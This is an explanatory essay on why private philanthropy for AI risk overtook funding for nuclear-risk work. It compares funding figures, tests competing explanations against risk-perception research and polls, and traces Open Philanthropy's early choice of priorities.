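# Why AI risk now attracts more philanthropic money than nuclear risk: the competing explanations

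## How much each field receives, and what each explanation predicts

Private donors have funded work to reduce the risk of nuclear war for decades, mostly through a handful of American foundations that support think tanks, university centres and advocacy groups. Philanthropy for risks from advanced artificial intelligence is much newer. In 2014 the field consisted almost entirely of two research institutes, which together spent $1.75 million. AI risk has since overtaken nuclear risk. Private grants for nuclear risk were about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020 and have shrunk since. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on AI risk, committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

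AI risk may attract more money simply because it feels newer. Forecasters may rate it as the bigger danger, or the danger may really have grown. Arms control may have stopped producing results that a foundation could show its board. The funding may also depend on a particular circle of donors, or on fortunes made in technology. Funders often explain the difference by saying that governments already spend heavily on nuclear matters. Choosing among these explanations requires figures that count roughly the same things for both fields, and most published figures don't.

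### What counts, and who did the counting

Here, nuclear risk funding means private grants meant to make nuclear war, nuclear terrorism or the spread of nuclear weapons less likely or less deadly. It excludes nuclear energy and weapons budgets. AI risk funding means private grants meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI through technical safety research, policy work or training researchers. It excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

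It is harder to decide which grants count as AI risk than which count as nuclear risk. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff separate this field from AI ethics, whose main concerns are discrimination, transparency and the distribution of power. But they acknowledge that both communities care about misinformation, job losses and independent auditing, so a grant for auditing AI systems could belong to either field.

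Nearly every figure for nuclear funding traces back to one database, the Peace and Security Funding Map, which draws on data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a donors' association. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) takes the $47 million average from the association's data. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists the map's yearly totals from 2016 to 2021.

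The figures for AI come from four sources. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly on existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The total includes a rough guess at the cost of safety researchers inside companies. For 2022 to 2024, the best tally is *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on grant databases. The latest numbers come from the funders themselves. They appear in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) and in a funder-by-funder table in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grantmaking platform.

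A dash in the table marks a year without a comparable total.

| Year | Nuclear | Source and scope | AI | Source and scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $47M (average, 2014–2020) | Toma; private grants | $1.75M | AI Impacts; budgets of two institutes |
| 2015 | same average | Toma | $3.3M | AI Impacts; budgets, some company research |
| 2016 | $45.9M | Funding Map; private grants | $6.6M | AI Impacts; same scope |
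| 2017 | $72.9M | Funding Map | $10.5M | AI Impacts; forecast |
| 2018 | $83.7M | Funding Map | — | |
| 2019 | $49.8M | Funding Map | — | |
| 2020 | $33.5M | Funding Map | — | |
| 2021 | $27.2M | Funding Map | — | |
| 2022 | — | | at least $32M | LessWrong overview; one fund, February to August |
| 2023 | $30–40M | Informal estimates from within the field | at least $76M | LessWrong overview; two largest funders only |
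| 2024 | — | | $111M to $216M | LessWrong overview; higher figure uses Coefficient Giving's own total |
| 2025 | — | | $508M to $566M | Sum of Manifund's table; lower figure uses Coefficient Giving's own total |
| 2026 | — | | $1.6B to $1.85B | Sum of Manifund's expected giving; lower figure omits the OpenAI Foundation |

### Reconciling the nuclear numbers

Annual giving varied widely around the $47 million average. It rose to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell for three straight years to $27.2 million in 2021. The average may also be inconsistent with the yearly totals. Giving from 2016 to 2020 averaged $57 million a year, so 2014 and 2015 would have to average about $22 million for the seven-year mean to be $47 million. That is possible, but the people who maintain the database may instead have added and reclassified grants between one reading and the next. Records of this kind often change.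 Manifund notes that one of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists for 2025 shrank from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks.

The MacArthur Foundation was one of the two largest nuclear funders until it announced in 2021 that it would wind the programme down, a decision it attributed to the midpoint review of a time-limited "big bet", according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. People in the field put its share of all nuclear philanthropy at 32%, while the foundation's own estimate was around 45%. Both figures are consistent with MacArthur's giving of about $15 million a year, which is 32% of the $47 million average and 45% of the $33.5 million total for 2020. It is only a guess that the foundation calculated its share this way, and its estimate covered civil society groups, mainly American ones, which could also raise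 the share.

The later estimates of $30 to $40 million a year come from the same subtraction, since $47 million less MacArthur's $15 million is $32 million. Toma expected $42 million, because the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy had announced a nuclear programme of about $10 million a year. But much of that money was to come from the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, and Longview had roughly $500,000 to grant on nuclear policy in 2023. The bottom of the range is therefore the safer estimate for that year.

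Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens had since set up a joint fund to spend $10.2 million over two years. According to Carnegie, the fund's first call drew nearly 500 applications, and the partners chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page puts the promising proposals in that round at more than $68 million. The grants covered about 8% of that amount, so a shortage of fundable work does not seem to be what limits nuclear philanthropy.

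### How far the AI total stretches

For 2024 alone, three figures are in circulation for a single funder. Coefficient Giving gave $46 million to technical AI safety research, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The LessWrong overview credits it with $63.6 million for that year, counting grants it judged relevant to reducing risks from advanced AI. The funder's own later figure is $168 million, which takes in technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", meaning the training and recruitment of people. Swap the last number into the overview's total and the whole field goes from $111 million to $216 million without a single extra grant. (The $111 million also includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, which is public money and strictly should come out.)

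Estimates for 2025 vary just as widely. Technical research alone accounts for $157 million of Coefficient Giving's grants. The public list for its main AI fund shows $324 million, while the funder itself reports $351 million, partly because the list omits some grants. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding a second fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general. The other funders in Manifund's table gave about $157 million, led by Longview with $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic with $30 million. Totals for whole funds run a little high because they include some grants for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly $34 million to AI. Some rows in Manifund's table also overlap because funders give to one another.

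The 2026 figures are even less certain because they are largely plans. Coefficient Giving's "over $1 billion" is backed by actual commitments, including $352 million in August alone, but Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that is no longer online. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is hard to classify because the foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its "AI resilience" programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Excluding that $250 million, the total is about $1.6 billion. Coefficient Giving also counts multi-year awards when it makes them, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, so commitments exceed what recipients spend in the year.

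The broadest count comes from a database called Trace. *Announcing Trace* reports that the database records $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders since 2003, some of it estimated. This is useful for showing how many funders have contributed, but not as an annual figure, because the total covers all years since 2003.

None of this changes which field receives more. The narrowest 2025 figure for AI risk, which counts only one funder's grants for technical research, is nearly twice what all nuclear donors gave in their highest recorded year. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That is close to the total that Carnegie Corporation of New York, the biggest remaining nuclear funder, says it has given to the cause since 1983, about $180 million.

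### When the lines crossed

In 2017 nuclear philanthropy was about seven times the size of AI safety spending. In 2023 the two largest AI funders together gave $76 million, nearly twice the highest estimate for the whole nuclear field. AI funding overtook nuclear funding sometime between those years, and 2021 is the best guess. Nuclear giving fell to $27.2 million that year, while three gifts to AI organisations totalled $30.6 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI received $11 million from Open Philanthropy.

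The date when AI overtook nuclear risk depends a little on how the money is counted. Open Philanthropy's $11 million covered five years, so someone who counts money when recipients spend it might choose 2022, when the FTX Future Fund alone put about $32 million into AI safety in seven months. Someone who counts it when donors give it would see AI move far ahead in 2021, because the Future of Life Institute, which works largely on AI, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million that year.

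Both lines were moving at the time. Had nuclear giving held at its 2018 peak, AI would have passed it around 2024.

### Government money reverses the ranking

The figures above cover only private money. The nine nuclear-armed states raised their spending on nuclear weapons by 19%, or $16.8 billion, in 2025, according to figures from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in Global Village Space's *US spends more on nukes than rest of world combined*. That implies a total of more than $100 billion for the year, which NationofChange's *Nuclear powers spend record billions on weapons while hunger and climate needs* (2026) equates to 32 annual budgets of the United Nations. Most of it buys warheads, missiles and submarines, and deterrence theorists and disarmers disagree about whether those make war less likely. Guesses at what governments spend on preventing nuclear war, rather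 than preparing for it, range from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Even the low end exceeds all private AI risk funding in 2025, though not the amount planned for 2026. Public funding for AI safety has been small by comparison. The LessWrong overview lists £100 million that the British government announced for a taskforce in 2023 and $10 million a year from the National Science Foundation. When government money is included, nuclear risk receives far more than AI risk, even though private donors give more to AI risk.

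### Three things to explain

It helps to separate the fall in nuclear giving, the rise in AI giving and the size of the gap between the two fields, because a good explanation of one may not explain the others.

MacArthur's departure alone cannot explain the decline in nuclear grants, which began earlier. Grants fell by 40% between 2018 and 2019 and by another third in 2020, but the foundation did not announce its exit until 2021. Multi-year grants that donors booked in 2017 and 2018 may account for part of the drop.

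Philanthropic funding for work on AI risk rose from under $2 million in 2014 to over $500 million in 2025. Growth has sped up. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments in 2025 and is on course to nearly triple them in 2026.

If nuclear philanthropy was $35 million in 2025 and AI philanthropy was $508 million, the gap was $473 million. It would have been 3% smaller if nuclear giving had stayed at its old average of $47 million, and 10% smaller if it had stayed at its 2018 peak. In dollars, then, almost all of the gap comes from the growth in AI giving. Explaining its size requires explaining why so much new money appeared and why so little of it went to nuclear work, and MacArthur is mostly irrelevant to both questions.

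### Effective altruism and its yardstick

Two of the explanations require some knowledge of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Campos and Schiff trace its influence on AI philanthropy to a merger of evidence-based giving with an older online community, the "rationalists", some of whom had worried about superintelligent machines since the early 2000s. Open Philanthropy, which shared the movement's outlook, had made $330 million in AI risk grants by 2023. Unlike ordinary foundations, these donors openly compare causes such as malaria, factory farming and pandemics, and ask what would have happened without their grant.

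Their usual yardstick has three parts. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem. Tractability is how much progress an extra dollar can be expected to buy. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already receives, from governments as well as donors. Effective altruists often write the three as a product, which requires a slightly more technical definition of tractability, as progress per proportional increase in resources:

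good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, so the product is good done per dollar. Splitting it up makes it possible to estimate each factor separately, and the last one takes only arithmetic. An extra $1 million adds about 3% to a field with $35 million a year, 0.2% to one with $508 million, and 0.001% to one with $100 billion. Nuclear risk is therefore either one of the most neglected of the great dangers or one of the least, depending on whether money spent on a new submarine counts as money spent on the problem. Toma says it shouldn't count, on the view that governments pursue narrow national security goals and private philanthropy is there to check them.

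### What each explanation predicts

The first explanation is perceived novelty, the feeling that a danger is new, regardless of how large it is or how fast it is growing. This feeling should influence anyone who follows the news, so the explanation predicts a wide range of donors, including foundations with no theory about which causes matter most, and a burst of grants soon after a danger reaches public notice. Familiarity alone would end the effect, so AI giving should fall as chatbots become ordinary, even if the systems keep getting more capable. Nuclear philanthropy should also have boomed at some point when fear of the bomb was new. Fading novelty could explain some of the decline in nuclear giving, but it would act slowly and could hardly explain a drop of two thirds in three years.

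If donors are responding to published risk estimates, the group of donors should be much smaller, limited to people who use forecasts to decide where to give. In practice, that means effective altruists and those they advise. Large grants should follow the estimates and grow when the estimates rise, and a credible downward revision should slow them. The predictions also depend on which outcome the estimates measure. A donor who cares most about extinction may rank the two dangers differently from one who cares about any global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity without ending it. If the estimates matter, these two kinds of donors should divide their money between the fields differently.

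Stalled arms control could explain only the nuclear side. Work on nuclear risk needs policy change in nine countries at once, as Toma points out, and progress in one is hard to sustain without similar moves in the others. When treaties are collapsing, this will discourage a foundation that pays for measurable results. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance* argues that more investment is unlikely unless donors adjust their expectations about impact or have their concerns addressed. By the yardstick, this is a fall in tractability. If this explanation is right, the donors who leave should be institutions with formal reviews, they should leave after diplomatic failures, and a new round of serious negotiations should bring some of them back. Their leaving would not increase AI funding unless they moved their money there.

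The explanation that the risk itself has grown makes the opposite prediction from much the same events. If donors respond to danger, funding should rise and fall with it, whoever the donors are. AI funding fits this pattern. Coefficient Giving says it is giving faster because powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and cites rapid progress in capabilities. By this explanation, a long stall in AI progress would reduce the grants. The same pattern should hold for nuclear weapons. Toma lists five ways in which nuclear danger had grown since 2015, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's build-up and the approaching expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. But nuclear philanthropy was smaller in 2021 than in 2016. Anyone who defends this explanation has to say why donors respond to one growing danger and not the other.

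The donor-network explanation attributes the giving to personal connections. A few people decided early that AI mattered, then advised the donors, founded the grantee organisations and trained the staff. If this explanation is right, giving should be highly concentrated and should start well before the public takes an interest, at a time set by the movement's internal debates. It should also be fragile, because a large part of it could disappear if a dozen people changed their minds or one big donor were ruined. Giving is indeed concentrated, with Coefficient Giving supplying about 70% of the 2025 total, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because a single very rich donor would produce the same figure without any network.

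Technology wealth is the other explanation for that concentration. It predicts that the donors made their fortunes in software, cryptocurrency or AI, that their giving follows asset prices with some delay, and that a market crash would stop it. Technology donors who have never heard of effective altruism should also favour AI, because they know the industry. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects the AI boom to set off a surge of new philanthropy, and the fortunes forming at Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious sources. Wealth helps explain how AI giving could reach a billion dollars in a year, but on its own it doesn't explain well why the money goes to AI safety, since a rich technologist could just as easily fund arms control. The cleanest way to separate wealth from the other explanations is a same-donor comparison, which compares what one donor gives to each risk and so holds that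 donor's values, contacts and wealth constant.

The remaining explanation is the funders' own, that they favour neglected causes. If so, the donors who favour AI should be those who compare causes explicitly and count government budgets when they do. They should have moved into AI while the field was tiny, and within nuclear policy they should fund work that no defence ministry will pay for. The most useful prediction is that a donor who relied heavily on neglectedness would be slowing down on AI by now, because the field becomes less neglected as money arrives. Private funding for AI risk is heading past $1.5 billion a year, while the nuclear consortium left more than $60 million of promising proposals unfunded in a single round. Yet Coefficient Giving is speeding up on AI. That is consistent with its own reasoning only if it thinks the importance or tractability of AI work has risen faster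 than the field has filled. The reasons it published in September 2026 are mostly of that kind: powerful AI may come sooner, and there are more projects worth backing.

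## The growth of nuclear philanthropy in the 1980s as a test of novelty

The best argument for novelty as an explanation is that people get used to old dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, nobody has used one in war since August of that year, and each year without nuclear war makes the danger easier to live with. Advanced AI has no such record. Its builders don't fully understand how it works, and there is fresh news about it every week. A new foundation president may also find it more attractive to open a programme on AI than to renew grants that predecessors have been making for decades. Novelty could influence donors without their noticing, and without their claiming that AI is the bigger danger.

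Psychologists have studied something close to this effect since the 1970s, so the novelty explanation has some basis in research. It can also be tested against history, because nuclear weapons were once new and AI risk was once an idea few people had heard of.

### Dread and the unknown

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein wanted to know why people's fears matched death statistics so poorly. Their method became known as the psychometric paradigm. Researchers ask people to rate how risky each hazard on a list is, then to rate the same hazards on other scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or after a delay, whether scientists understand it, and whether it is new or old. They average the ratings for each hazard and look for scales that rise and fall together. If the hazards people rate as catastrophic are also the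 ones they dread, both scales probably reflect one underlying factor.

In an early study, students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and service club, and risk experts rated thirty activities and technologies on nine scales. The four groups gave quite similar ratings. Later studies used longer lists, and two factors kept appearing. "Dread" combines lack of control, a feeling of dread, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown" describes hazards that are new, that people can't observe, that science understands poorly and whose harm is delayed.

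In the early study, people rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. They saw its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, delayed and deadly, so it ranked high on both the dread and unknown factors. On the map of 81 hazards that Slovic published in *Science* in 1987, nuclear war was also among the most dreaded, but it was only about average on the unknown factor because people had a fair idea of what the bomb would do.

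Slovic also argued that hazards that are both dreaded and unknown get so much attention because even a small accident can look like a signal that the experts have lost control and that worse will follow. A fatal train crash, by contrast, reveals little about trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but transformed the American nuclear industry. If AI is dreaded and unknown in the way nuclear power is, a chatbot's strange behaviour might move donors more than a near miss with missiles would.

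Slovic's results also pose a problem for the novelty explanation. High perceived risk and demands for strict regulation were associated mainly with dread, and much less with how unknown a risk was. Few things are more dreadful than nuclear war, so a donor who felt as Slovic's raters did would have good reason to fund work to prevent it.

In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) repeated the exercise with 1,004 risks, including nuclear energy and AI. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky each was, and another of 2,360 people rated them on nine scales. Two components again accounted for almost 80% of the variation, but the first, which resembled dread, accounted for most of that and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The unknown factor did not fully reappear, because some of its scales, such as new versus old, correlated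 with the first component at least as closely as with the second. This makes it hard to show that newness has an effect of its own. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes to AI may have changed since.

### Which danger the public fears more

Polls allow a more direct comparison. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) put the same question to 1,101 adults a month later. The research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list, three things that might cause extinction in the next 100 years, and compared the answers with an earlier British poll that did use a list.

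| Poll | How people answered | Nuclear war or weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Choice from a list | 55% | 17% |
| Britain, July–August 2024 | Their own words | 42% (includes other weapons of mass destruction) | 9% |
| United States, August 2025 | Choice from a list | 55% | 16% |
| United States, September 2025 | Choice from a list | 51% | 12% |

Nuclear war ranks first by a wide margin every time. People name AI less often when they have to think of it themselves than when they choose from a list, whereas they name climate change more often, at 58% in the open question against 38% from the list. If newness made AI vivid, we would expect people to think of it unprompted. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may worry about looking silly.

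The age breakdown in YouGov's August poll is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity breeds fear. Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to say they understood what AI is "a great deal" (34% versus 5%), and also more likely to choose it as a likely cause of extinction (21% versus 11%). These are small subsamples, though, and the younger group was also much more likely to choose climate change.

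In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about various threats to humanity and, separately, how likely each was to wipe humanity out. Seven in ten thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do so. AI ranked just above an act of God for concern, and below pandemics and climate change.

This doesn't mean that people dismiss the danger from AI. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), American voters and AI experts rated 18 large-scale AI risks. Both groups thought existential outcomes were less likely than economic or ethical ones but far more damaging, and voters thought existential outcomes were more likely than experts did. But belief in the danger doesn't seem to produce much urgency. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled said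 AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

People worry more about AI's present harms than about existential risk. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, participants remained more concerned about problems such as job losses and discrimination even after reading dramatic warnings about humanity's future. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. It found that messages about jobs and children did best, while existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group.

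Two further studies, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), apply Slovic's approach to AI. Both start from psychologists' finding that, for many technologies, people who consider the technology useful also tend to consider it safe. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, described research in which perceived usefulness shaped people's overall view of AI more strongly than fears about safety did.

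Nuclear risk would get most of the money if donors shared the public's feelings. But foundation boards are small groups of wealthy or well-briefed people, and we can infer little about them from these samples. Donors' behavior when each danger was new is better evidence.

### Why donors turned to the bomb in 1981

In 1981 the sculptor and philanthropist Sally Lilienthal met in her San Francisco living room with Lew Butler, a civic leader, and Owen Chamberlain, a physicist who had won the Nobel Prize, to talk about ways of changing the world. Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) reports that Chamberlain told them nuclear weapons were a much bigger problem than any other and would destroy civilisation unless people got rid of them. Butler recalled that the group fell silent, then agreed, and went on to start a foundation.

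Chamberlain had worked on the Manhattan Project, so the bomb was not new to him. His reason was the size of the danger. The story comes from a fundraising page and has probably become neater with retelling, but it fits Ploughshares' account of the period: more than 56,000 nuclear weapons in the world, missiles on alert on both sides, and fifty nuclear tests that year.

The MacArthur Foundation's interest began with a board member, Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser. Benedict, Platz and Schlater, in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, discuss what moved him. Kennette Benedict, who ran the foundation's peace and security programme from 1991 to 2005, recalls rising tension with the Soviet Union, Ronald Reagan's talk of building more weapons, and a field that thought about little except deterrence. Many young people had stayed out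 of security studies in disgust at the Vietnam War. (Benedict puts the world's arsenal at the time at about 70,000 weapons, which is nearer to the peak a few years later, so some of the decade may have run together in memory.)

Carnegie Corporation of New York followed in 1983 under a new president, the psychiatrist David Hamburg. Its programme was called "Avoiding Nuclear War".

The big foundations arrived when the bomb was nearly forty years old, though there had been earlier donors. Albert Einstein chaired a committee of atomic scientists that started raising money in 1946 but didn't last long. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first Pugwash conference of scientists in 1957, and the Ford Foundation supported arms control research well before 1981. Nobody seems to have a good total for those decades, so a modest early boom is possible. But no lasting group of nuclear funders like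 that of the early 1980s formed in the first years after Hiroshima, when the shock was greatest.

New ideas about nuclear weapons may have helped to keep donors interested in the 1980s, which would fit the novelty explanation. In 1983, scientists proposed that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", which made extinction a more serious possibility. But that proposal can't explain why Ploughshares was founded in 1981.

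Another, more mundane reason for the timing is that the MacArthur Foundation received most of its founder's fortune only after his death in 1978. It could not have become a large nuclear funder much earlier, whatever its board thought about nuclear weapons.

### AI risk when hardly anyone paid for it

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that people would then need a way to control it. For decades almost nobody funded work on the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 with backing from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute first aimed to hasten advanced AI, then turned to the dangers over the next few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute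 at Oxford in 2005, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011.

These groups had a few researchers and relied on small budgets and individual gifts. Regular grants for the field appear in the record only from about 2013. In 2014, when the Singularity Institute was fourteen years old and Good's argument was almost fifty, the field still spent under 4% of what nuclear work received in an average year.

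Funding for AI risk has grown as the idea has aged, the opposite of what we would expect if novelty attracted the money. Novelty to the general public is also an unlikely explanation, because AI funding most likely overtook nuclear funding in 2021, and most people probably first heard about AI risk after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

### A new idea, new events or a new field

"Novelty" can mean at least three things. The danger may be a new idea, new events may bring it back to mind, or the field working on it may be so new that early grants have an unusually large effect. The timing of donations in both fields counts against the first as an explanation for giving. Donors took decades to respond to the bomb in large numbers, and AI risk drew the least money when it was least familiar.

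New events explain the growth better. Wiesner was reacting to a particular confrontation, and polls show how quickly an old danger can feel urgent again. In YouGov polls, the share of Britons who named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose from 38% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the shares for every other cause stayed about the same. Such worry also fades. According to AP-NORC (2026), the share of Americans who thought the war had raised the chance of nuclear weapons being used fell from 71% in March 2022 to 49% in February 2026, and the share who thought the war had raised it "a lot" fell from 25% to 10%. The question's wording changed slightly between the two polls, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

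Foundations have been much steadier than that. Ploughshares and Carnegie still fund nuclear work, and MacArthur stayed for about four decades. Events may explain why a programme opens, but not why it survives for so long. The timing in 1981 also doesn't show whether donors were responding to new events or to a growing risk. Arsenals were expanding and relations were worsening, so a donor tracking the danger would have acted at the same time as one reacting to headlines.

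The new-field explanation has the best support. MacArthur put much of its early money into fellowships, young scholars and small centres. Benedict and colleagues describe Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation as tiny when the grants began, and the foundation provided some of the first funding for Harvard's Belfer Center in 1984. Around 1992, experts whom MacArthur supported discussed cooperative security with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a programme for members of Congress. Such conversations led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which used federal money to help Russia dismantle weapons. Benedict has an obvious interest in giving the foundation credit, and the senators might have developed the programme anyway, but small grants plausibly influenced a large public budget.

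But this sort of novelty is really the neglectedness argument and has little to do with Slovic's scales. That argument applies to any field with few people working in it, whether the danger is old or new. It was a far stronger reason to enter AI risk in 2010 than it is for the grants of 2026.

### Freshness and fatigue in donors' own accounts

When nuclear donors have cited novelty, they have meant new people. Wiesner hoped that graduate students would ask "rude questions" and force established scholars to think again. Four decades later, bringing in new voices was still one aim of the MacArthur Foundation's closing nuclear programme, which made 52 grants worth about $30 million between 2021 and 2024.

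There is less evidence of fatigue. When the MacArthur Foundation looked back on its decision to stop, it described North Korea's missile tests and the collapse of diplomacy with Iran as live crises, which suggests it didn't consider the subject stale. Inside Philanthropy reported that peace-related grants make up less than 1% of all giving and that fewer than 20% of surveyed funders call the issue "very important" to their work. Those numbers could reflect boredom, but they would be the same if most funders had never been interested.

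Benedict comes closest to describing fatigue, with the remark that the war in Ukraine raised awareness of nuclear weapons to a level not seen for 25 or 30 years. That implies a long lull in public attention after the Cold War. Yet nuclear philanthropy reached its recorded peak in 2018, during that lull.

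## Open Philanthropy's choice of AI as a priority, 2013 to 2016

Few foundations have deliberately chosen between nuclear weapons and AI, so most left no record of comparing the two. Open Philanthropy is the main exception. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell to look for good causes beyond the proven programmes that GiveWell usually recommended. By 2016 its staff had reviewed about a dozen possible catastrophes, from asteroids to antibiotic resistance, and published their reasons for preferring some to others. They explained fairly clearly why they preferred other causes to nuclear weapons, and were unusually open about who was friends with whom.

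### The shortlist of June 2014

Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014) ranked biosecurity (pandemics and biological weapons) first among three leading candidates, research on deliberately cooling the planet second, and AI third. Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, was lukewarm about AI. Most AI researchers weren't worried about powerful autonomous systems, and he would normally have deferred to them. He kept AI on the list partly because he couldn't find a rigorous public assessment that explained their lack of concern. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, added a note that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did.

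Berger's reasoning started from how long humans have existed. If they had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their odds of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Natural dangers are therefore probably small, while human-made ones have no such track record. This argument gives a reason, rather than just a feeling, for worrying more about new dangers, but it also applies to nuclear weapons, which are only decades old.

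Berger thought the three candidates could do more extreme direct harm than anything else the staff had examined, except nuclear weapons. He left nuclear weapons off the list because the field was more "crowded", the staff's word for the opposite of neglected. Philanthropists gave it tens of millions of dollars a year, and he knew of no other catastrophic risk, apart from climate change, that received more than single-digit millions.

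### A brief look at nuclear weapons

Berger left open whether nuclear philanthropy had important gaps. Nick Beckstead, a contractor Open Philanthropy had hired from Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, did much of the research into that question. In October 2014 he interviewed Carl Robichaud, a nuclear grantmaker at the Carnegie Corporation, according to Open Philanthropy's published notes (2014).

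The staff's findings appeared the following year in Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a "shallow investigation" meant to help decide what deserved further research. They went through the field's aims and found little room in most of them:

- Experts saw few ways for a new donor to advance American and Russian arms cuts while relations were tense, and stockpiles had been falling anyway.
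- Governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large nonprofit, were already working to keep nuclear material away from terrorists.
- Universities and think tanks already ran many programmes on India and Pakistan, where experts thought a nuclear war most likely.
- Advocacy in the United States and policy research in other countries had less money. The gap abroad was larger, but experts warned a newcomer against starting there, because it would need local staff and local knowledge.

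Staff had doubts about what the next nuclear grant could do, but the past record was better than this list suggests. They reported a general belief that foundation grants had helped create the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which eliminated 7,514 warheads, about 15% of the American and Russian total in 1991. AI safety had no comparable achievement in 2015.

They spent much less effort on the danger itself. They hadn't thoroughly investigated how likely a nuclear war was or what it would do. As they understood it, the risk of global escalation had fallen a great deal since the Cold War, although some of the people they interviewed thought total nuclear risk had risen. GiveWell's *Nuclear security*, which seems to be an earlier version, called a global nuclear war "extremely unlikely", and the later version dropped "extremely".

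Staff also doubted a claim that war between India and Pakistan could threaten a billion people with starvation, noting that China had large grain reserves and that people could eat crops that normally feed livestock. These objections are reasonable, but Coefficient Giving had not checked the underlying climate and crop models, and its view of how much nuclear war mattered rested largely on impressions.

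### Whether government money makes nuclear risk less neglected

Part of the argument that governments already take care of nuclear risk is that leaders have a strong incentive to prevent a nuclear war, which would kill their own citizens, perhaps within their term of office. They have less incentive to prevent some other catastrophes, because the future generations who stand to lose most can't vote them out. Government budgets seem to support this argument. The American agency that maintains the country's warheads requested $12.6 billion for 2016, including $1.9 billion for non-proliferation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had €344 million in 2014.

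But Open Philanthropy didn't apply this argument consistently. The American government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, more than twice that non-proliferation budget, and Berger still put biosecurity first. He argued that governments and philanthropists have different incentives, and that a private grant might influence a much larger public budget.

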